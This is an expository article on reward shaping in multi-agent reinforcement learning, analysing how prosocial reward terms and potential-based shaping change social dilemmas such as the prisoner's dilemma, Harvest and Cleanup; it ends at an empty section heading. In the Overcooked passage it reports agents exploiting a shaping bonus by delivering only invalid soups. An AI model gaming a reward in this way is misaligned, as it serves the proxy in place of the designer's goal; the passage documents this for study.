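# Agent motivation and game structure in reward-shaped multi-agent learning

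## Social dilemmas and reward shaping among learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to build systems that must act alongside one another and to study in simulation how cooperation arises and breaks down. Much of the research on cooperation concerns social dilemmas, in which each agent can gain by defecting although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Agents that learn only from their own rewards usually do badly in these dilemmas. A common remedy is reward shaping, in which the researcher adds a term to the reward an agent trains on, often one that depends on what the other agents receive. Agents trained this way often cooperate. How to describe what the added term did is less obvious and depends on a few definitions from machine learning and game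 theory.

### Markov games and equilibrium

A reinforcement learning agent gets no instructions about which action is right. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, while the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning consists of adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over time:

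$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) explains that a value nearer 0 puts more weight on immediate rewards. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

With several agents the standard model is the Markov game. In the definition that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give, it consists of the following items, here written as a tuple:

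$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, (A_i), p, (r_i), \gamma \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, and $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. The transition rule $p$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. The tuple also includes a discount factor and, for each agent, a reward function $r_i$ that may depend on everyone's actions. If the reward functions are all identical, the agents form a team, and if they sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

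A best reply is a policy that earns an agent at least as much as any other policy would, given what the other agents do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best reply to the others, so no agent gains by deviating alone. A policy is dominant if it is a best reply whatever the other agents do.

Learning agents normally adjust to the rewards they receive rather than compute equilibria. Because they all adjust at once, each agent's environment keeps changing. Wong and colleagues note that if agents that learn best replies settle, they must be at an equilibrium. Equilibrium analysis therefore gives a reasonable first guess at where training will end, though training may never settle, or may settle somewhere the analysis did not predict.

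### Three two-player dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker" payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives the higher payoff either way, so it is dominant. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium,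 even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses inequalities that cover this game and its relatives. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 > 5). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both.

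Stag Hunt has only fear, with the ordering R > T ≥ P > S. Two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while a hare is a safe catch. Chicken has only greed, with the ordering T > R > S > P. Each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that, if players do not randomise, Stag Hunt has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Chicken has two in which exactly one player defects.

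In a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so a remedy only has to help the players reach it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a remedy also has to remove the incentive to defect, because each player would gain by defecting from mutual cooperation.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of whole policies, because a single choice between cooperating and defecting is a poor model of activities such as fishing or maintaining an irrigation system. They define a Markov game as a sequential social dilemma if it has a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies whose long-run payoffs, when the policies are matched against each other, satisfy the inequalities above. Two such games have become standard tests, and both take place on a small grid where an apple is worth 1 point.

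Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents share a resource that they can exhaust. It derives from a game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples regrow only near other apples. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot is 0.05 per step if three or more apples remain nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 20 steps with three or more apples nearby and 200 with only one. If the agents take every apple in a patch, none regrow there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

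Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which someone must give up individual reward to produce a benefit that everyone shares. Apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, which slows their growth and stops it once the river is dirty enough. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the cleaner has to leave the field to do it. In both games, agents can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent and 1 point from the agent that fires it.

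Agents rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves tend to fail in both, and incentives are one reason. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple, but every agent loses the regrowth. It also can't save the patch by holding back alone, since another agent may eat what it leaves. Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent, which bears the whole loss of regrowth itself, learned to harvest sustainably. Groups first got better at finding apples, then began to wipe out the stock after about 900 episodes. At their worst, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

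The other reason is that restraint is hard for agents to learn even when it would benefit them. The reward for eating is immediate, while the damage appears much later, mixed with the effects of other agents' actions. Hughes and colleagues call this temporal credit assignment, and discounting future rewards makes it harder.

The failure has persisted with newer algorithms. In *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), agents that learned from individual rewards reached a mean return of 67 in an open version of Harvest and 0 in Cleanup, against 420 and 970 for agents with a common reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also reports that ordinary learners rarely clean the river. But whether selfish learners fail depends on the rules of the game. In the experiment by Perolat and colleagues, the groups eventually recovered without any social term because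 agents learned to hit one another with a beam that removed its target from play for 25 steps, which left fewer agents harvesting at a time and reduced the pressure on the apples.

It is also unclear which of the three small games Harvest and Cleanup resemble. Perolat and colleagues describe taking as typically dominant in commons problems, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Guo and colleagues found different incentives when they measured the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in mixed groups. In their open Harvest, the motive to defect was fear, because a single defector did severe damage, but an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, as in a Stag Hunt. In Cleanup, the motive was greed, since an agent gained by shirking once enough others were cleaning. But the "cooperators" were agents trained on a common reward, and the "defectors" were agents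 trained on individual rewards. The comparison therefore covers only two learned policies out of a vast number. A subtler defector that harvests carefully and takes slightly more than its share might well do better than either. The result is good evidence that the games are dilemmas but weaker evidence about their equilibria.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Researchers often try to improve how agents do in these games by adding to the reward, without changing the map or the apples. They distinguish the extrinsic reward, which the environment gives under its rules (apples and fines), from an intrinsic reward, which the designer computes separately and adds for training. The learning algorithm uses the sum of the two. For instance, in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) write each agent's reward in Harvest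 and Cleanup as an environmental part plus a social part.

Reward shaping is generally meant only to help an agent learn faster, by adding intermediate signals to a task that gives a reward only at the end. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) points out that these signals can also change which behaviour is optimal. That is a fault if the designer only wanted faster learning, but it is often the goal in a social dilemma, where the behaviour that was optimal for each agent led to a poor outcome for the group.

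The main social terms are these:

- Shared reward gives every agent the same signal, typically the group's total, and milder versions mix own and other payoffs, as in U = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff, where α is the prosocial weight.
- Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues adapted from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, subtracts one penalty when an agent earns less than the others and another when it earns more.
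- Social value orientation, which McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took from social psychology, sets a target ratio between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others, expressed as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and penalises departures from it.
- Social influence, the proposal of Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pays an agent for actions that change what other agents do, compared with what they would have done had it acted differently.

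In symbols, with $a$ and $b$ as the weights on being behind and being ahead, inequity aversion among $N$ agents replaces the extrinsic reward $r_i$ by

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

and social value orientation replaces it by

$$u_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{target}} - \arctan(\bar r_{-i}/r_i)\right|$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the others' average reward and $w$ sets the strength of the term. Because apples arrive at different moments for different agents, both methods in practice compare running totals in which older rewards fade.

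Shared reward, inequity aversion and social value orientation are other-regarding terms, which depend on the rewards other agents receive. Social influence is not other-regarding because it depends only on what other agents do, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence another in an uncooperative way. Other-regarding terms need information that is easy to supply in a simulation but hard to get elsewhere. Mohamed and colleagues observe that people do not see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and that carmakers have no reason to report their vehicles' objectives to one another.

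### Better motives or an easier game

If agents trained with such a term leave apples on the trees, we could naturally attribute their restraint to what they have come to value. The names of the terms suggest this explanation, and McKee and colleagues call social value orientation an intrinsic motivation. The same literature also describes the method as a change to the game. Hughes and colleagues write that inequity aversion works by "changing the effective payoff structure experienced by agents". *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) says its shaping rule turns each round of a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game whose only equilibrium is mutual cooperation, while leaving the environment's dynamics unchanged. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the experimenters edited one player's payoff table so that mutual cooperation paid that player most, then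 remarked that the edit could be read as an intrinsic reward. These descriptions raise the question of whether the agents' motives caused the restraint or the designer gave them an easier game.

Whether conflict comes from the agents' rewards or from the structure of the game matters to anyone who uses simulations to reason about agents with no common authority. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) models Thomas Hobbes's state of nature as a grid on which agents farm their territory or invade their neighbours', and it adds an "invasion bonus" to the reward. If the agents invade one another, the cause could be the lawless condition or the bonus. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) put four large language models into a repeated game of attack or restraint and told them to rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. War broke out in 65% of two-player games and 81.3%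 of three-player games, which looks like an effect of structure. But the models differed widely in how readily they attacked under identical instructions, and a model may not act on the ranking in its prompt. Chupilkin does not claim that the results carry over to states.

Agents with some added concern for one another might keep the peace in a simulated world without courts or police. An optimist could conclude that the absence of authority does not by itself produce conflict, because agents with better motives faced the same conditions and refrained, and that the practical step is to work on what agents value. A sceptic could answer that these agents never faced the same conditions, because the designer had already removed the gain from attacking, and that the simulation therefore gives no evidence about places where that gain remains.

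## The argument that caring about others' rewards creates a new game

The sceptic's reply depends on what a game is. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A game consists of its payoffs as well as its players and their moves.
2. An other-regarding term changes the payoffs.
3. The change alters what it is rational for the agents to do.

If all three hold, agents that cooperate after training with such a term have not solved the original dilemma, because they have played a different game in which cooperation was already in each agent's interest.

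Garrido-Merchán (2026) reaches the same conclusion through an example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between the vocabularies of game theory and reinforcement learning. The example replaces each player's reward in a prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both players' rewards. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player now gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if exactly one defects and 2 if both defect. Each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Garrido-Merchán calls the result "a different game with a different answer", and accepts that changing the rewards may be the right engineering decision, but insists that it "must be reported as a change to the problem" and not as a faster way of solving it.

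The monograph puts road tolls in the same category. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one whose travel time in hours equals the share of drivers using it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. A planner would send half the drivers down each road, for an average of 45 minutes, and a toll on the second road worth half an hour of travel time produces that split. The drivers have responded to a new price rather than found a way out of the original congestion problem, and on the sceptic's view agents with an other-regarding term do the same.

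Premise 1 follows from the usual definitions. The tuple that defines a Markov game includes the reward functions, so Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, treat the tuple with shaped rewards as a transformed game. By this standard, any added term that is not zero everywhere makes a new game, however small the term is. Garrido-Merchán points out that the standard graduate textbook, by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, instead takes each player's preferences as basic and treats payoffs only as numbers that represent them. Doubling every payoff then gives a second description of the same game.

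Either way, changing what a player prefers changes the game, provided that "payoff" means the quantity the agent maximises (its effective payoff) rather than the apples it collects under the rules (its material payoff). Premise 2 then follows almost automatically, but whether Premise 3 holds depends on the size of the added term and on the game it is added to.

### The weights at which the game changes

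The simplest case is the mixture U = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff. A player with α = 0 is selfish, a player with α = 0.5 counts both payoffs equally, and a player with α = 1 cares only about the other. If both players have the same α, the row player's effective payoffs are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R | S + α(T − S) |
| Player defects | T − α(T − S) | P |

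The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection don't change, because both players receive the same reward in those outcomes and it makes no difference how a player weighs its own reward against the other's. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls by α(T − S), and the payoff for cooperating with a defector rises by the same amount.

Cooperation is the best reply to cooperation when R exceeds T − α(T − S), which rearranges to

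$$\alpha > \frac{T-R}{T-S}$$

It is the best reply to defection when S + α(T − S) exceeds P, or

$$\alpha > \frac{P-S}{T-S}$$

The numerators are the two motives for defecting, greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Each threshold is one of these divided by T − S, the difference between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is 2, fear is 1 and the gap is 5, so the thresholds are 0.4 for greed and 0.2 for fear. Below 0.2 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.2 and 0.4 fear has gone but greed remains, so the game is Chicken. Above 0.4 cooperation is dominant. A second prisoner's dilemma, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, has more fear than greed. Its thresholds are 0.25 for greed and 0.5 for fear, so the game is a Stag Hunt between those values.

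| T, R, P, S | α | Lone defector | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Chicken |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperation dominant |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | Stag Hunt |
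| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | Cooperation dominant |

If greed and fear are equal, the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which cooperation is dominant. For example, with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, both thresholds are 1/3.

The thresholds also show that the example of summed rewards is a little too general, because mutual defection can remain an equilibrium even when both players care about each other's rewards as much as their own. Summing the rewards is the same as setting α = 0.5 and doubling every payoff. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium if 2R > T + S and T + S > 2P. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet both conditions, but some prisoner's dilemmas fail the second. With 4, 3, 2 and 0, the sum is 4 whether one player defects or both do, so neither player gains by leaving mutual defection. If P were 2.5, a player who left it would reduce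 the sum from 5 to 4.

### A coordination problem that selfish players lack

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, players with a moderate α have to predict each other's choices, while selfish players don't, because defection is best for them whatever the other player does.

Take the second game at α = 0.3. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and both players prefer it to mutual defection, which is also one. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating has the higher expected effective payoff if

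$$3q + 1.2(1-q) > 2.8q + 2(1-q)$$

which requires q > 0.8. In this game the required confidence is 2 − 4α for any α between the thresholds, so it falls to 40% at α = 0.4. At 0.3, a player who is only 70% sure of the other does better to defect. Two players who both want to cooperate can therefore both defect, without either making a mistake.

In the first game at α = 0.3, the problem is who gives way. There are two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each one player defects and receives a material payoff of 5 while the other cooperates and receives 0. The total of 5 is more than the 2 that selfish players would receive between them, but the cooperator receives less than the 1 that each selfish player would get. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 5α − 1, which is one half here, so both defect a quarter of the time.

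This complicates the claim that the designer simply gave the agents an easier game. Between the thresholds, the new payoffs explain why cooperation can be rational, but not why the agents cooperated. If agents with α = 0.3 reliably reach mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt, something else must also help, such as their starting policies or how they explore.

A term for the other player's reward can also help in a game that was a Stag Hunt from the start. Suppose R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. A selfish player should cooperate if it is more than 67% sure that the other will, and a player with α = 0.3 should cooperate if it is more than 37% sure. The term makes mutual cooperation easier to reach, but mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium, and mutual defection remains one. This is consistent with an observation in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) that a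 reward proportional to the group's mean helps learners converge to the better equilibrium of a Stag Hunt.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, analysed coordination games of this type using basins of attraction. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. When each agent could give some of its reward to others, the agents reached the equilibrium with the highest total reward more often. Wang and colleagues preferred gifts to direct shaping because shaping requires the strong assumption that someone can force the agents to be prosocial. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* makes a similar criticism, that work on shaping often doesn't explain where the additional rewards come from.

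### Different payoffs with the same best replies

When the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α = 0.1, premise 2 is true and premise 3 is false. The tuple has changed, since a lone defector now gets 4.5 instead of 5, but defection is still dominant, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. If agents with this weight learned to cooperate in a one-shot game, the sceptic couldn't explain it by saying that cooperation had become rational.

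Game theorists have a name for the relation between the two games. They are strategically equivalent if every player has the same best replies in both, and in that case their equilibria coincide. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, describes two changes that always have this property. One is to multiply all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, for instance 5. The other is to add an amount that depends only on what the opponents do, such as 10 dollars in every outcome where player 2 plays a particular strategy. Together they make up a positive affine transformation:

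$$u_i'(a_i, a_{-i}) = k_i\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + c_i(a_{-i}), \qquad k_i > 0$$

Here $a_i$ is player i's own action and $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's actions. To find a best reply, a player compares its own actions while holding the others' fixed. The term $c_i(a_{-i})$ is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels, and multiplying both sides by a positive number doesn't change which side is larger.

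Tewolde also proves a converse. Among transformations that work on each player's payoffs separately, outcome by outcome, only positive affine ones preserve the equilibria of every game. A particular game may still keep its equilibria under many other transformations. The theorem does not cover prosocial weights, because they compute one player's new payoff from the other player's old one.

In some games, though, the weight does amount to a positive affine transformation. In the earlier game with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, whatever the other does. With α = 0.2, the net cost of cooperating falls to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This is the original cost multiplied by 0.4, and everything else in the payoff depends only on the other player's action, so the game is strategically unchanged. The same holds in any two-player zero-sum game, where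 the other's payoff is minus one's own. The mixture reduces to (1 − 2α) × own payoff, so every α below 0.5 just rescales it.

The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 remains a prisoner's dilemma at α = 0.1 for a different reason. The gain from defecting falls from 2 to 1.5 against a cooperator and from 1 to 0.5 against a defector. The first gain drops by a quarter and the second by half, so rescaling the payoffs could not produce both changes. Defection is still the better choice in both cases because the α term reduces each gain without eliminating it.

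Rescaling one player's rewards doesn't change how selfish players behave, but it can once they care about each other's rewards. Suppose the designer counts player 1's rewards in dollars and player 2's in dimes, so that player 2's numbers are ten times larger, and both players have α = 0.1. Against a cooperator, player 1 gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 by cooperating and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5 by cooperating and 1.9 by defecting. Cooperation is now dominant for player 1, but player 2 still does best to defect, so player 1 gets a material payoff of 0. A prosocial weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how the players' units compare, which can't be inferred from selfish players' best replies.

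Two games with the same best replies aren't necessarily the same dilemma either. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits any finite game into parts, one of which, the nonstrategic part, consists of payoff differences that depend only on what the others do. (Candogan and colleagues use "strategically equivalent" more narrowly than above, for games that differ only in this part.) The nonstrategic part doesn't affect where the equilibria are, but it greatly affects how good they are. The paper shows that changing it can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

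The prisoner's dilemma shows how a game can change while rational play stays the same. Subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates makes mutual cooperation worth 0 to each. A lone defector now gets 2, a lone cooperator still gets 0, and mutual defection still gives each player 1. Defecting still gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But both players now prefer it to mutual cooperation, so the dilemma has disappeared. Premise 3's test for a new game considers only behaviour, so it would not detect this change.

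The analysis so far covers a single round. In Harvest and Cleanup the agents meet repeatedly, and an agent's action now can affect what the others do later. Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever. If there is no known last round and each can see what the other did, this is an equilibrium when the discount factor γ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 for T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. With α = 0.1, a lone defector gets 4.5, and the threshold falls to 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. At γ = 0.45, for example, the small weight that made no difference in one round makes cooperation an equilibrium in the repeated game. The subtraction of 3 also changes the repeated game, because it makes mutual cooperation worth less than mutual defection, so no discount factor can sustain cooperation.

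At a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, which is common in practice, mutual cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria of the repeated game between selfish players. Selfish learners usually end up defecting, even though cooperation can also be rational for them. Adding an other-regarding term might still work by removing the temptation to defect in each round, but the sceptic can't say that it made cooperation rational for the first time.

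### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has its own class of reward changes that leave the equilibria alone. In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a function Φ that gives every state a number, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves to a lower one. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, write out what happens to an agent's return over a whole sequence of states:

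$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each later state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can affect that. Every policy therefore loses the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. If the episode ends after finitely many steps, the potential of the final state also remains. The agent may be able to influence which state that is, so Lu and colleagues require terminal states to have a potential of zero.

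A designer could use this in Cleanup by making the potential rise as the river gets cleaner. An agent would get a small reward as soon as it removed waste, long before any apple grew, and might learn sooner what cleaning does. But it would lose that reward as the river got dirty, and while the river stayed clean, its reward would be reduced by (1 − γ)Φ at every step. Over time it would gain nothing from the potential, and its incentive to leave the cleaning to someone else would be as strong as before.

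Lu and colleagues prove a two-part theorem for games with any number of players. The first part is that if every player's shaping term is potential-based, the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original, even if the players have different potentials. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of this part while Lu and colleagues' article was under review.

The second half is that the potential-based form is necessary, but only in a limited sense. Lu and colleagues show that if a term is not potential-based, there may exist some transition rule and some reward function for which the equilibria change, not that they change in every game. Under such a term, two routes between the same states can collect amounts of shaping that differ by Δ. Their proof constructs a game in which player 1 can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second, and nobody else's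 actions have any effect. The direct route earns an original reward of Δ/2 and the detour earns nothing, so player 1 should go directly. The shaping then adds Δ more to the detour than to the direct route, which puts the detour ahead by Δ/2.

The other players in this game don't affect the outcome, so nothing about social dilemmas follows from the proof. In particular, it doesn't show that a term outside the potential-based class changes the equilibria of any given game. The prosocial term is outside the class because it depends on the agents' actions, not only on the states they pass through. (A one-shot game has only one state to act in, so potential-based shaping could only add a constant.) Yet with α = 0.1 the equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is unchanged. To find out whether a term changes the equilibria of a particular game, one has to work out the best replies in that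 game.

Most shaping in practice has no such guarantee. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* notes that it usually consists of bonuses for particular events. One of the paper's examples is Overcooked, a game in which two simulated cooks prepare soup together. The game's built-in shaping gives 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one that can't earn the delivery reward because it has the wrong ingredients. In 150 test episodes, cooks trained with this bonus delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid, and 386 of these contained one onion instead of the required three.

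### Which equilibrium the agents learn

Reward shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach even when it preserves the set of equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a small game for two agents. First, agent 1 chooses between a safe path, which has a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. The safe path and a match on either action are the three equilibria in which neither agent randomises. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, since agent 1 would do better by taking the safe path.

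Devlin and Kudenko trained agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents ended at the best outcome 72% of the time. Agents given a "good" potential of 5 at the start, 10 on entering the risky path and 15 after a match reached the best outcome every time. Agents given a "bad" potential, which put the 15 on a mismatch instead, never reached it and settled on the safe path, which is also an equilibrium of the original game.

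If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards under the good potential telescope to −5 on all three paths. They are +5, +5 and −15 for a successful match; +5, −10 and 0 for a mismatch; and −5, 0 and 0 for the safe path. The potential gave the agents no net reason to prefer any of the three, yet it raised the share that reached the best outcome from 72% to 100%.

For comparison, a last set of agents received plain bonuses that were not derived from a potential function. They got 5 points for entering the start, 10 for the risky path and 30 for the mismatch. These agents learned to mismatch consistently, although each mismatch loses 10 points in the original game. The bonus outweighed that loss, so the agents were playing well in a game that the designer had changed.

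Potential-based shaping can have such a large effect because it changes the estimates from which agents start learning. These agents keep an estimate of how valuable each action is in each state and update it from experience. Devlin and Kudenko prove that adding a potential-based term has the same effect on an agent's behaviour as raising its initial estimates by Φ. A single learner in a fixed environment eventually corrects bad estimates, so they only slow its learning. With several learners, early estimates determine what each of them tries, which determines what the others learn, and the group may settle permanently on different behaviour.

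The sceptic's argument fails at premise 3 for potential-based shaping terms. These terms leave the agents' goals and the game's equilibria unchanged, and the agents do better because they start with more useful beliefs rather than better motives. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one agent with potential-based shaping led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward. The agents improved within the original game, which the sceptic's argument would rule out if it applied to every added reward.

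It can also be unclear whether a change in results reflects a change in the equilibria. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* tests a layout of Overcooked in which a counter separates the cooks, so one of them, the supplier, has to pass ingredients to the other. The shaping rewarded events such as putting an ingredient in the pot. The average return was 65.6 when both cooks shared this reward. When the same points went only to the cook who performed the event, the supplier stopped passing ingredients and the average return was 0.4, although the team's total reward for each event was unchanged. But both cooks still received half of the reward for every valid delivery, so the supplier still had something to gain from passing ingredients. The supplier may have failed to learn what was in its interest, rather than its interest having changed, and the experiment doesn't separate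 these explanations.

### Incentives of a fixed size

Whether an added reward term changes rational play can depend on the scale of the original rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* compares two ways for agents to reward each other, only one of which uses fixed amounts.

The fixed version is an older method called MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), in which agents exchange tokens worth x points. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation then pays R + 2x, a lone cooperator gets S + x, and a lone defector gets T − x. Cooperation is at least as good as defection against either action if

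$$x \ge \max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

With T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, the requirement is x ≥ 1, so a token of 1 is just enough. If all four payoffs are multiplied by 10 and the token stays at 1, defection is dominant again. Against a cooperator, an agent gets −8 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −29 by cooperating and −20 by defecting. Whether a token of a given size replaces the dilemma therefore depends on the scale of the payoffs, even though multiplying them by 10 is a positive affine transformation and changes nothing for agents without tokens.

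The paper's method, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), uses reward differences instead. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it received. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that amount, and both agents adjust their rewards by this difference. Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. It reports T, the cooperator replies with S − T, and the defector's reward becomes T + (S − T) = S, while the cooperator's becomes S − (S − T) = T. This swaps the temptation and sucker payoffs, which gives the same table as α = 1. Cooperation is dominant because R > S and T > P, and it stays dominant if all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. (The paper calls the result a coordination game, but agents with a dominant action don't need to coordinate.) The thresholds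 for α are also unaffected by these changes, since they are ratios of payoff differences.

The experimenters changed the scale of the rewards while agents were learning to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game, and 12-agent Harvest. In one condition the scale rose steadily to about five times its original value, in another it shrank to about 2%, and in a third it started at ten times the original and rose in steps. These changes had little effect on DRIVE. It dipped in a fourth condition, in which the scale oscillated and sometimes came close to zero, but it recovered each time. MATE with a token of 1 maintained cooperation only in Harvest under the steady increase. Elsewhere its cooperation fell considerably, in some cases below that of agents with no incentives.

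The inequality for x explains only part of this. It predicts failure when rewards grow and the token becomes too small, but MATE also did badly when rewards shrank, and the token should then have been more than large enough. The token may have outweighed the rewards it was supposed to supplement, so that the agents learned mostly about tokens. Either way, if a researcher reports only that agents cooperated with "a bonus of 1" and leaves out the payoffs, readers can't tell whether the dilemma was still there.

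## Rules, material payoffs and preferences as separate parts of a game

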